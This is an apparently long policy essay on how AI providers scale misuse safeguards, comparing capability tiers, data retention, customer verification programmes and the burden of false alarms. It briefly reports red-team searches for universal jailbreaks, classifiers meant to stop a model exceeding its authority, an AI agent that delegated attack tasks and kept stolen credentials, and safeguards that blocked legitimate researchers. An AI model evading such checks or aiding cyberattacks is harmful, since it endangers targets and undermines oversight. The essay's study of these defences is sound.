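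The cybersecurity classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive tasks in tests where nobody tried to get around them. Anthropic also paid outside testers to look for a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across a wide range of requests. They found none in more than 1,000 hours, although the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic thinks that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, so it aims to make them so slow and costly that it can detect an attempt before anyone uses it at scale.

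This aim answers the objection that the Covered Models rule stores more data about people whose access to dangerous skills is no greater. With its classifiers working, Fable 5 performs about as well on cybersecurity tasks as Opus 4.8, which customers can use with zero data retention. But if the classifiers fail, the user has something close to Mythos 5. The classifiers delay misuse, and the stored activity gives Anthropic a way to use that time. Stored data may also help the company find harmless requests that the classifiers wrongly caught, which would eventually let it loosen them.

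### What a higher tier requires at each company

Many AI companies accept that more capable models need stronger safeguards. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, compared the published policies of twelve developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found capability thresholds in nine and measures against misuse of released models in all twelve. The principle doesn't determine how much monitoring each tier should bring, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind both leave that largely to their own discretion.

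| Company and tier | What the tier requires | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Covered Model | 30 days' storage by default and automated review | Which models to designate, and which customers to exempt |
| OpenAI: High | Sufficient safeguards before release | The type and amount of monitoring |
| OpenAI: Critical | Sufficient safeguards during development as well | The type and amount of monitoring |
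| Google DeepMind: Tracked Capability Level | An assessment of the remaining risk, and internal approval before external release | Whether monitoring is among the safeguards |
| Google DeepMind: Critical Capability Level | The same, plus a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable) | Whether monitoring is among the safeguards |

The latest published version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. A commentary from that month, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, noted that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company announced in August 2026, with Astra close to that level, that it was rewriting the document. OpenAI therefore had to work out many of the details for its first Critical model as it went along.

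For Astra, OpenAI widened the context that its monitoring uses for high-risk users and trained the model to refuse a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts it considers risky. It also introduced classifiers that check Astra's reasoning and actions, and can stop a task if the model seems to be exceeding its authority. OpenAI warned that these checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. The classifiers add a great deal of monitoring, but they are meant to catch a misbehaving model, and a customer with bad intentions could still give Astra instructions that it is authorised to follow.

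The *Frontier Governance Framework* is more recent but no more specific. OpenAI commits to tailoring safeguards to a model's capability "as appropriate". Its monitoring tools include classifiers, automated detection, human review and investigations, but the framework sets no storage period or amount of review for any tier. OpenAI also believes that monitoring after release may be a better defence against influence operations, such as covert election campaigns, than testing a model's capabilities beforehand. A provider that waited for a model to cross a capability threshold before monitoring closely might therefore start too late for that kind of harm.

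OpenAI also has discretion over storage, and its decision can depend on the customer as well as the model, whereas Anthropic's default covers every customer of a designated model. When OpenAI withdraws zero data retention from a customer for a particular model, it keeps that customer's content in encrypted logs on its own systems, but nobody reads the content unless the law requires it.

Google DeepMind states the proportionality argument most openly. When it published an earlier version of its framework, Google DeepMind (2025) said it aimed to address risks "in proportion to their severity". It published the current version, 3.1, of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) on April 17. A model reaches a Critical Capability Level when it could, without safeguards, contribute to severe harm. Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels for significant but less severe harm, to which the company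 applies its process proportionately. If a model reaches neither level, Google DeepMind considers its risk acceptable under the framework without further safeguards.

Once a model reaches either level for misuse, Google DeepMind develops a set of safeguards, tests them and assesses the remaining risk. The set "may include" monitoring, account moderation and user verification. A model could therefore pass review with little extra monitoring if its other safeguards performed well enough. The framework is more definite about protecting the model's files from theft. It recommends a specific level of security for every Critical Capability Level on misuse, with examples such as background checks for staff with sensitive access.

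In its assessment, Google DeepMind considers whether another public model is equally capable and less well protected, since releasing its own model would then add little risk. This reasoning is correct for a single release, because uplift depends on what people can already get elsewhere. But if every company reasoned this way, one poorly protected model could justify weaker safeguards on all the others. Google DeepMind acknowledges the related problem that some safeguards are worth much less to society unless the whole industry adopts them.

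These decisions are also hard for outsiders to check. A review of the new version, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, found it better overall than its predecessor but still reliant on internal judgement, with limited external accountability. Leaving monitoring to discretion lets a company fit its safeguards to each model, but makes it difficult for anyone else to tell whether monitoring has increased with capability.

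### Whether more protection has to mean more monitoring

The weak step in the argument is from stronger safeguards to closer monitoring. A higher tier may well justify stronger safeguards, but a provider could supply them by restricting access to the model, without monitoring the remaining users any more closely.

For example, OpenAI acknowledged that its restrictions on Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions would stop some agencies and businesses from using the model to fix weaknesses in their own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Monitoring affects everyone who uses the model, but it burdens each of them less than restricting access burdens the few people who need the ability and can't get it.

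Restriction seems better than monitoring when a provider can separate the dangerous ability from the rest of the model and few people have a legitimate need for it. Building attacks on hardened systems comes close to meeting both conditions. Attackers also need ordinary programming, but it meets neither condition, because millions of people have legitimate uses for it and a provider could withhold it only by withholding the whole model. The case for monitoring is therefore strongest for general abilities that someone can combine over many requests to cause harm.

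Vetting also doesn't remove all the risk. Someone can steal an approved organisation's login, or one of its employees can misuse the model. Anthropic limits Mythos 5 to approved partners and also stores records of what they do with it. If vetting reduced the ten malicious customers in the invented example to one, monitoring would prevent $2.5 million of damage. Monitoring a few hundred partners would probably cost much less than the original $1 million, so it could still be worthwhile, and it would affect far fewer people.

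The companies' disagreement over storage is further evidence that capability does not determine how a provider should monitor. Both have concluded that checking single requests is not enough for their strongest models, and they differ mainly over who should hold the data. OpenAI has kept zero data retention available for its frontier models, even after rating one of them Critical. It argued that compulsory storage can conflict with customers' own security duties, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. It also plans to search for patterns across a customer's requests, using storage that the customer controls.

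Because misuse of a stronger model could do more harm, a provider could also increase monitoring only for accounts whose activity looks risky. OpenAI already does this for accounts it considers high-risk. This approach would spare most customers, including firms like Larkfield, the extra monitoring, but the provider must first identify the high-risk accounts. A careful attacker using a respectable firm's login might not look risky until the provider had already examined the account's activity over several weeks.

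## The case for grading customers and uses instead of models

Instead of using capability tiers, providers could base scrutiny on who is using a model and for what purpose. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher could ask this as part of routine work, and someone planning harm could ask it in the same words.

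A provider that judges only the text has to treat both people alike, so it either risks helping the second person or obstructs the first. A better classifier would not solve this, because the question doesn't contain the information that separates the two people, and either of them can claim to work on vaccines. Wybitul therefore wants providers to look outside the conversation, at identity documents, institutional affiliations and government certificates.

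A model's tier is also only a partial guide to what a particular user can do with it. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that users can extend a finished model with software tools, extra computing power and data that nobody else has. In autumn 2025, for example, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Smaller models can also match larger ones on some tasks when given more computing power to work through a problem. Two customers using models in the same tier may therefore pose very different risks.

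Grading customers could also spare most of them the extra storage that a rule based on the model imposes on everyone.

### Borrowing from DNA screening

DNA suppliers check who their customers are, but usually ask for proof of a legitimate purpose only when an order contains a sequence of concern. Wybitul proposes much the same for AI. Experts would sort sensitive knowledge into categories by risk, and each category would have its own access requirement. In his example from pathogen biology, basic knowledge stays open to everyone, gene-editing protocols require an ID check, and questions about viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. If it is unclear whether an answer belongs to a restricted category, the system can give the answer but keep a fuller record.

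Verification would clearly benefit legitimate users whose questions a provider already refuses, because they could get an answer by proving who they are. But it would add an obstacle to questions that the provider now answers. Wybitul estimates that a crude system requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect about 0.85% of queries. Most of the burden would fall on biologists, as with Fable 5's classifiers. The design is also untested, and AI providers would have to write the categories themselves and recognise them in conversation.

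### One model, two kinds of customer

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are a good test of this view because they are one model under different safeguards. Anthropic said at their launch that Fable performed effectively the same as Mythos in sessions where Fable's safeguards did not intervene. It released Fable to the public and gave vetted security organisations Mythos, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Capability can't explain this difference in treatment, so the reason must be what Anthropic knows about the customer.

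Anthropic also matched access to the customer's work. It planned to lift the biology and chemistry safeguards for the biologists it admitted, but to keep the cybersecurity ones in place. A virologist's credentials are good evidence that she needs help with viruses, but they don't justify helping her build software attacks.

Permitted uses can widen while capability rises, as they did with the next release. Fable 5.1 is stronger than Fable 5, yet Anthropic lets the public use it to find software flaws, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Anthropic still redirects requests to turn those flaws into working attacks. It changed only the rule for finding flaws, because it had decided that this use was mainly defensive.

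Anthropic's retention rules, however, "follow the model" regardless of the customer, so they covered both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The two models therefore provide more support for grading customers when a provider decides what to unlock than when it decides what to store.

### Trusted access for cybersecurity

Since October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers for customers. All three include Mythos models as well as the less capable Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5.

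| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming software flaws | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised test attacks and the tools for them | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 |

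An individual shows a physical government ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number, and describes its security work. For Red Team Access, a company's own testing team must also document the company's security programme and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. The team must also provide professional certificates, published work or a redacted test report. Anthropic and the US government review applications for Specialized Access together. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, though demand has slowed Red Team decisions.

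Approval reduces the number of blocked requests but does not end monitoring. Every tier still bans extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data, among other things. Anthropic also requires data retention from everyone who enrols, unless their organisation already has an exemption for the Fable or Mythos models. Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 are not Covered Models, so ordinary use of them does not trigger the 30-day rule. A security team using these two models accepts data retention because of the access it wants, not because of the model's tier.

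A security firm needs separate approval to use this access for clients. In the simplest arrangement, the firm's staff operate Claude, review the work and give the client only the finished product. DNA suppliers ask whether a buyer is the end user out of a similar concern.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) notes that the request "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come before a repair or an attack. The company began piloting Trusted Access in February 2026, and by April it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The programme is now called Daybreak and has two levels. Daybreak Blue covers defensive work such as analysing malware and checking repairs, and individuals can apply. Daybreak Red covers advanced security assessments and is open only to approved organisations.

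OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, intended use and ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Approved customers get fewer refusals, but only for work on systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and they cannot pass access on to their own customers. Approval does not include zero data retention. OpenAI also compares suspected misuse with outside intelligence about known attackers, partly to find approved accounts that someone has taken over.

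### Trusted access for biology

Biology programmes opened more slowly. In August 2026 Anthropic still limited professional biologists and chemists to its Opus models while it enrolled the first participants in an access programme developed with the US government. By November life scientists could apply for Mythos 5.2, with 30-day retention by default. The Life Sciences Verification Program adjusts the safeguards for research and development but leaves those in other fields in place.

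OpenAI has separate arrangements for its general and specialised models. For the general models, *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks applicants for a verifiable identity and affiliation, authority to apply on their organisation's behalf, and a research purpose that fits the organisation's mission. A DNA supplier asks for much the same evidence when it verifies a customer's legitimacy.

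The specialised models, called GPT-Rosalind, come in two tiers. Discovery is for everyday tasks such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, and Research is for work at the frontier. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, Discovery customers use an older model and face stricter monitoring than Research customers, who can also use a newer model based on GPT-6. The capability argument recommends the opposite, with stricter monitoring for the stronger model. Research customers presumably get lighter monitoring because they have passed a further review. Of these programmes, GPT-Rosalind is the clearest case of a provider setting monitoring by the customer's standing.

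### Know-your-customer proposals

Banks must identify their customers to guard against money laundering and terrorist financing. Several authors propose similar "know your customer" rules for AI, and they differ mainly over when the check should happen.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, proposes vetting customers before giving them access. A developer would first write a policy on which uses justify access to a model with dual-use capabilities, which can serve both helpful and harmful ends. It would then collect information about each applicant's intended use, identity and trustworthiness. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares this kind of vetting with the justification and authorisation that laboratories require before anyone handles hazardous biological materials. It would also let providers withdraw access from users who try to get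 around safeguards, so access would depend on a customer's later conduct as well as the original application.

Wybitul would wait to verify users until they ask for something in a restricted category. A commercial ID check costs less than $2 per user, and it would deter some people and leave a record for investigators if something went wrong. Access to the most dangerous categories would depend on existing certificates, such as government approval to handle dangerous pathogens. Checking late spares everyone who never asks a sensitive question, but it requires a classifier that can detect such questions. Checking earlier avoids that requirement but burdens people who may want the model for ordinary tasks.

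Proposals for cloud computing would check whoever buys the computing power. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes requiring sellers to identify buyers at the time of sale, along with a global registry of chips and checks on where the chips are after a sale. The proposal aims to let governments halt the training of very powerful models, so the rules would focus on the amount of computing and not on signs of misuse.

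A similar check could help with open-weight models, which have no provider watching their use. Someone who rents hardware to run a large one would have to identify themselves to the cloud company, which would help a later investigation. The check would not show the cloud company what the customer asked the model, and it would not cover people who own suitable hardware.

### Objections to relying on the customer

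A vetted account is worth more to a thief than an ordinary one because it comes with fewer refusals. Both companies have responded by making the accounts harder to steal. OpenAI requires individuals in its programme to use a physical security key and returns those who don't to standard access, as Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports. At least every seven days, Anthropic's customers must replace the codes that connect their software to Claude. On December 15, 2026, Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived codes even for Defense Access. These measures should stop many thefts, but a provider still needs some monitoring to notice the ones that succeed.

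Insiders are harder to stop because their credentials are genuine. OpenAI's terms for biology research make the employer partly responsible for stopping them. An applicant confirms that it has channels for reporting misconduct, reviews who has access, separates the duties of privileged staff and has a named person responsible for insider threats. It must also report any suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours. A large drug company probably has most of these controls already, but a laboratory of four people can hardly separate anyone's duties. Stricter rules on insiders will therefore exclude more small laboratories.

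Access limits have already excluded some users. GPT-Rosalind launched only for vetted enterprise customers in the United States, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a specialised AI model for drug discovery*, and Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to American organisations. Even a well-qualified applicant can be rejected. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a security researcher describes being turned away after passing the ID check, although Anthropic had approved the same person immediately. One complaint doesn't show how often this happens, but a company that relies on automated checks also needs a way to correct their errors.

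Supporters reply that access tends to widen. Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* that OpenAI opened the model to eligible organisations worldwide in June 2026. OpenAI also has a separate plan for university laboratories, but only American ones. Anthropic accepts small testing firms without the usual accreditation if they have been registered for a year, employ two certified testers and can document recent work. OpenAI also plans to reach small hospitals and water utilities through security companies that would run the models for them. This would protect a hospital's computers, but it wouldn't help an independent scientist do her own research. For researchers in countries without recognised certificates, Wybitul suggests that providers work with regional authorities and approve people individually in the meantime. That seems workable for hundreds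 of applicants but much less so for hundreds of thousands.

The June 2026 suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed how hard nationality is to check. On June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic, with immediate effect, to keep both models from foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone until the government lifted the controls on June 30. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed their own nationality controls. Checking where an organisation is registered is much easier than checking the nationality of each employee, and a driving licence, which Anthropic accepts as ID, usually doesn't establish nationality. A supporter of customer grading can fairly answer that nationality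 is a poor guide to intent and that most of these programmes do not depend on it.

The more important point for the argument is that no document can prove purpose. A redacted report shows what a testing team did in the past, and a signed statement makes it easier to punish a lie, but neither shows whether the current target has consented to the test. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that checks on identity and use are not expected to stop all misuse, and describes them as an addition to the company's existing safeguards.

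### Combining the model's tier with the user's standing

Most of these objections count against relying on the customer alone. A combined design uses the model's tier to set the minimum safeguards and the user's standing to adjust what is available above that minimum.

OpenAI proposes a version of this for cybersecurity. Its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (April 2026) argued that "risk isn't defined by the model alone" and that defences should grow with capability. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*, published the same month, combined the two ideas in one principle: "the more powerful or permissive the capability, the stronger the vetting". The principle applies to monitoring too. OpenAI also wants to be able to restrict users after approving them, for example by reducing how much they can use a model or moving them to a lower tier.

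Daybreak partly puts this into practice. The table below shows that users need higher standing to get fewer refusals from newer and more specialised models.

| Model | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol | Standard refusals | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Standard refusals | Standard refusals, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
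| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard refusals | Standard refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

OpenAI requires a minimum level of monitoring at the top of this scale. Customers with zero data retention must set up Private Safety Processing, OpenAI's automated search for patterns of misuse, before using GPT-6 Cyber.

Others besides OpenAI support the general idea. Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, want rules for organisations and cloud services to complement rules for models, not replace them. Wybitul expects the case for verifying users to strengthen as models learn more, because the same knowledge becomes more valuable to professionals and more dangerous if misused. Neither proposes OpenAI's scheme. Anthropic's practice comes close to it, since retention depends on the model and the abilities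 Anthropic unlocks depend on the customer.

The design leaves open whether a trusted customer should be monitored more or less than others. OpenAI's April plan calls for more monitoring, because a vetted user meets fewer refusals and so can do more damage. GPT-Rosalind's tiers apply less monitoring to organisations that have been vetted more thoroughly. Anthropic does both. It requires security teams to accept data storage when they enrol, but its *Claude Mythos 5.2* lets eligible teams that already have zero data retention keep that arrangement until customer-held storage is ready. Those teams can use the less restricted model with less of their data stored than an ordinary Fable customer.

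The answer matters for the theft at Larkfield, the hypothetical hospital software firm. Larkfield has a good reputation, so a provider that graded only customers would watch it lightly, and the thief would benefit. If Larkfield uses Fable 5 on the default terms, the provider still stores the thief's requests. If Larkfield's good standing has earned it an exemption from storage, the provider can again only check single requests. A combined design protects against stolen accounts more reliably if good standing can change who holds the stored activity but not whether it is stored.

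## The case against storing and reviewing more

Changing who holds the records does not satisfy people who object to keeping them at all. Their reasons depend on whose conversations are stored. A law firm may breach its duty to clients by letting an outside company keep their secrets, while an individual subscriber's main worry is who might read the records later.

### Confidentiality in law, medicine and banking

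Professionals in regulated industries often give AI models other people's confidential information. A lawyer might ask a model to summarise a client's admissions, or a banker might ask it to check the figures for an unannounced merger. Many of these customers told Anthropic that only their own staff could review flagged conversations. Their industries tightly restrict who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports, and their own reviewers already have the training and clearance. Anthropic's reviewers are outsiders under those rules, even if there are few of them and the company carefully logs their access.

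Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) warned that the 30-day storage rule would override a company's zero-retention contract for any traffic sent to the new models. JetStream Security (2026) repeated its own warning to users in medicine, finance and law when Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on July 1.

Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, goes further and says that such storage violates the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR. That is too broad, because the GDPR lets a supplier store personal data with a lawful basis and a suitable contract. Customers described a more practical difficulty to Anthropic, much of which was the work of approving and auditing another company to hold their most sensitive data.

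### Ordinary users, courts and thieves

Individual subscribers have similar worries but much less bargaining power. Anthropic designed its later compromise with more than 100 customers, including banks and public bodies, and its account mentions no group that spoke for individual users. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* notes that the June policy still applies to non-enterprise subscribers. Axios reports that OpenAI's alternative also excludes ChatGPT's consumer plans.

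A court can order a provider to keep conversations it promised to delete. The New York Times and other publishers sued OpenAI over copyright, and in 2025 a court ordered the company to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including ones users had erased. Dataconomy reported that the order affected ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team users, but not Enterprise customers or those with zero data retention. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, called it "a sweeping and unnecessary demand".

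The lawsuit is probably the critics' best evidence. It had nothing to do with misuse, yet it forced OpenAI to keep chats past their deletion period, and most of the people whose chats were kept had no part in the case. Customers with zero data retention were protected.

Forrester raised a related concern about governments. It noted that Anthropic's 30-day window matched a White House executive order on AI, and it described safety monitoring and "potential government visibility" as adjacent. The connection looks weak, because the order concerns companies sharing models with the government before release, not customers' conversations. But courts and police can demand stored records even without the order.

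Thieves can also take what a provider stores. Security Arsenal, a security firm, thinks AI companies' information about their business customers is attractive to state-backed hackers. If a provider keeps a month of conversations from thousands of firms, a thief can look for all of them in one place.

### Lost research

Storage can deter people who test AI models. In June the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because storing the prompts would have exposed its private questions. Outsiders lost an independent measurement of the strongest model on general sale.

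Other researchers object to being blocked. CX Today's *Fable 5’s Double Exposure* reports that the model's safeguards caught legitimate researchers in biology and other sensitive fields. Security Arsenal warns that misuse classifiers can flag malware analysis and the fake phishing emails that companies use to train their staff. It advises security teams to arrange a way to appeal before a provider's enforcement disrupts authorised work.

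These complaints are mainly about classifiers, and storing less would not resolve them. Fable 5 routes most biology requests to a weaker model regardless of the customer's storage terms. But storage and review directly harm researchers when a reviewer mistakes a month of legitimate work for a pattern of misuse and closes the account.

### How Anthropic's rule changed

Customers resisted the rule from the start. Microsoft restricted its internal use of the new models, according to Willing. On August 19, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, an alternative to storing customers' data. A day later, Reuters reported that Anthropic planned to let business customers hold the data themselves, still for 30 days, and had been working on the change for months.

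Anthropic announced the new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, at the start of September, after consulting a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators treat as important to the global financial system. In the meantime, eligible firms received the temporary exemption from storage. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on November 23 that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers, which meant that large customers had won their main demand in less than six months.

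Under the new system, a customer stores its prompts and Claude's answers in its own cloud account, protected by its own encryption keys and access rules. Automated systems scan a rolling window of this activity for signs of serious misuse, such as stolen logins or attempts to develop biological or cyber weapons, and create an alert called a Safety Case when they find a pattern. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the alert contains no prompts or responses, and that neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud company's can read the conversations behind it. The customer's security team collects the alert and investigates. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud, the cloud company runs the monitoring itself, which further separates customers from Anthropic.

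Anthropic changed who holds the data, but the data is still stored. An example from Pogorelec helps explain why. Anthropic's September threat report described an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. A monitoring system that discarded each session as it ended would have had difficulty linking the sessions.

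Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* attributes this statement in support of the system to Munish Kumar Sharma, Wells Fargo's chief information security officer: "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection". The statement is not neutral evidence, because Wells Fargo helped shape the design and Anthropic chose which endorsements to publish. It still suggests that big customers objected mainly to outsiders holding and reading their data, and could accept automated monitoring of their staff, which weakens the case against storing anything at all.

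### When the customer reviews its own flags

Customers can sometimes review their own activity better than Anthropic can. If someone uses a Larkfield developer's login at three in the morning, Larkfield can ask the developer whether she was working. A bank's security team knows which test attacks it has approved, while Anthropic would have to guess from the text.

The alerts would, however, warn a front company that its activity had attracted attention. In a small firm, the person who collects the alerts may be the person whose activity triggered them. Anthropic limits the system to eligible organisations, which should keep out many front companies but not dishonest employees of respectable companies.

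Patterns across customers also become harder to see. If an attacker used stolen logins from five firms, each firm would hold one small part of the evidence and might reasonably dismiss it. A provider that held all five parts could connect them.

OpenAI's design preserves some of this ability. OpenAI can use an alert's category and severity to decide whether to act against an account. A customer that disagrees can choose to share the conversations in an appeal. Anthropic says its flags go directly to the customer, whose people "take it from there". If Anthropic receives no comparable signal, it depends on the customer to act on anything the checks on single requests miss.

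Customers may have reasons not to report misuse. A company that discovers an employee attacking a competitor might quietly dismiss him rather than tell the police. The new US policy on DNA synthesis doesn't rely on that choice, because verified screeners will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities.

Anthropic also gives up a way to improve its classifiers, because it does not train them on the customer-held data. If a bank clears a hundred false alarms, Anthropic may never learn that they were false. The original rule reduced privacy, but it might at least have led to fewer mistakes.

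### The burden of false alarms

Serious misuse is rare, so even an accurate system produces far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a provider handles 10 million sessions and 10 of them are malicious. If its system detects 90% of malicious sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones, it raises 9 true flags and about 10,000 false ones, so only about one flag in 1,100 is real.

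If a human reviewer spends ten minutes on each flag, the work takes about 1,670 hours, or a full week for 42 people. Reviewers would spend nearly all of that time reading innocent people's conversations. Detecting every malicious session would add only one more true flag. Reducing the false alarm rate to 0.01% would help much more, eliminating about 9,000 false flags.

Analysing whole accounts could reduce false alarms, since the system would rarely make two unrelated mistakes about the same small account. But many mistakes are related. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave Axios the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software and, in a later conversation, about remote access or what security tools can detect. That person could be preparing an attack or doing routine work as a security engineer. Analysing more of the engineer's work might make a false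 alarm more likely.

The burden therefore falls unevenly. If 1% of harmless sessions in biology and cybersecurity cause a false alarm, and the alarms occur independently, a biologist with 200 such sessions has an 87% chance of at least one. A DNA supplier resolves a false match by asking the buyer about it, but when an AI company's reviewer reads and clears a conversation, the user may never know.

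### Reviewing only one tier or subject

A provider can reduce the workload by storing and analysing activity only for its strongest models, or only for certain subjects. The table below extends the invented example. It assumes that one session in ten uses the top tier and one in fifty concerns biology or cybersecurity. The figures are averages, so some are fractions.

| What the provider reviews deeply | Sessions | Malicious sessions among them | True flags | False flags | Malicious sessions missed |
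|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10 million | 10 | 9 | 10,000 | 1 |
| Top tier, if misuse is concentrated there | 1 million | 6 | 5.4 | 1,000 | 4.6 |
| Top tier, if misuse is spread evenly | 1 million | 1 | 0.9 | 1,000 | 9.1 |
| Biology and cybersecurity, at 1% false alarms | 200,000 | 8 | 7.2 | 2,000 | 2.8 |

Restricting review to the top tier cuts false alarms by 90% whether malicious users prefer the strongest models or are spread evenly, so four reviewers could be enough instead of 42. But each flag is more likely to be real only if malicious users prefer the strongest models. If they are spread evenly, about one flag in 1,100 is still real, and the provider misses nine in ten malicious sessions. A tier's value for monitoring therefore depends partly on which models malicious users choose, and capability tests cannot measure that.

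The missed sessions may matter even on weaker models, which can sometimes outperform stronger ones by generating more tokens. Goemans and colleagues note that DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model, beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by generating 1.5 to 2.5 times as many. Some malicious users may also switch to models that nobody monitors.

Restricting review by subject performs best in this example, but only because I assumed that most of the malicious sessions concern biology or cybersecurity. It would overlook fraud, covert election campaigns and planned violence. The provider would also need a classifier to identify sessions on the chosen subjects, and a user who disguised a question well enough to get past it would escape the deeper review.

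### Whether automated review and short storage are enough

Supporters of storage reply that hardly anyone's conversations reach a human reader and that the provider soon deletes them. The example largely bears this out, since 999 of every thousand sessions would never reach a reviewer. A second automated check could further reduce the number of conversations staff read. If it dismissed 95% of the false flags and one of the nine true ones, staff would read about 508 conversations instead of 10,009. Real systems might do worse, because the second check could easily flag many of the same harmless conversations as the first.

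*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, a critique that the education company DeepLearning.AI published in August 2026, replies that even when employees cannot see a conversation, the company's software can still read it. The software has to unlock the data to scan it, wherever it is stored. The critique contrasts this with large cloud companies, which it expects to leave customers' data alone unless a warrant, court order or similar legal process requires otherwise. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published its specific criteria for what counts as unsafe, so customers couldn't predict what would trigger a flag.

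Short storage limits also have exceptions for the conversations that most need protection. According to the same critique, Anthropic's general policy lets it keep flagged content for up to two years. In the invented example, 99.9% of flagged conversations are harmless, so almost everything Anthropic keeps longest would come from innocent people, unless reviewers clear those conversations promptly and Anthropic then deletes them.

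Critics could reasonably prefer a provider to store content only once it has grounds to suspect a particular customer. Under what OpenAI calls Safety Retention, if it needs to investigate or prevent severely risky activity, it can withdraw zero data retention from that customer for particular models, then store the content its classifiers flag and have people review it. This leaves other customers unaffected, but it can start only after something has aroused suspicion, when the earlier conversations are already gone. OpenAI also gives the customer written notice beforehand, which is fair if the firm is innocent but warns a firm that is misusing the models.

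Automated review and short storage periods answer most of the objection to strangers reading private conversations, but they do much less about court demands, theft and unclear rules. Storing logs with the customer reduces the provider's role in court demands and theft, although a customer's servers can also be hacked. DeepLearning.AI's critique notes that neither company had said whether logs on those servers could be obtained through a lawsuit against the AI provider.

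Customers have to take much of this on trust for now. OpenAI has since published a technical paper on its system, but as of August neither company had published an independent audit of its design. DNA suppliers, by contrast, will soon have to pass NIST's tests.

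## Does misuse become more dangerous as models improve?

People who argue for capability tiers assume that a malicious person can do more damage with a stronger model. If that is true of only some kinds of misuse, a provider that stores more data about users of its strongest models may be collecting much of it from the wrong users.

Evidence on this question comes from capability tests, controlled trials and reports of misuse. Capability tests show what a model can do without restraints. Controlled trials show how much better people perform with a model than without one. Reports of misuse show what criminals and governments have done so far, but only in cases that somebody noticed.

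### Breaking into a simulated company

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that imitates a small, weakly defended company. AISI reported that the model finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

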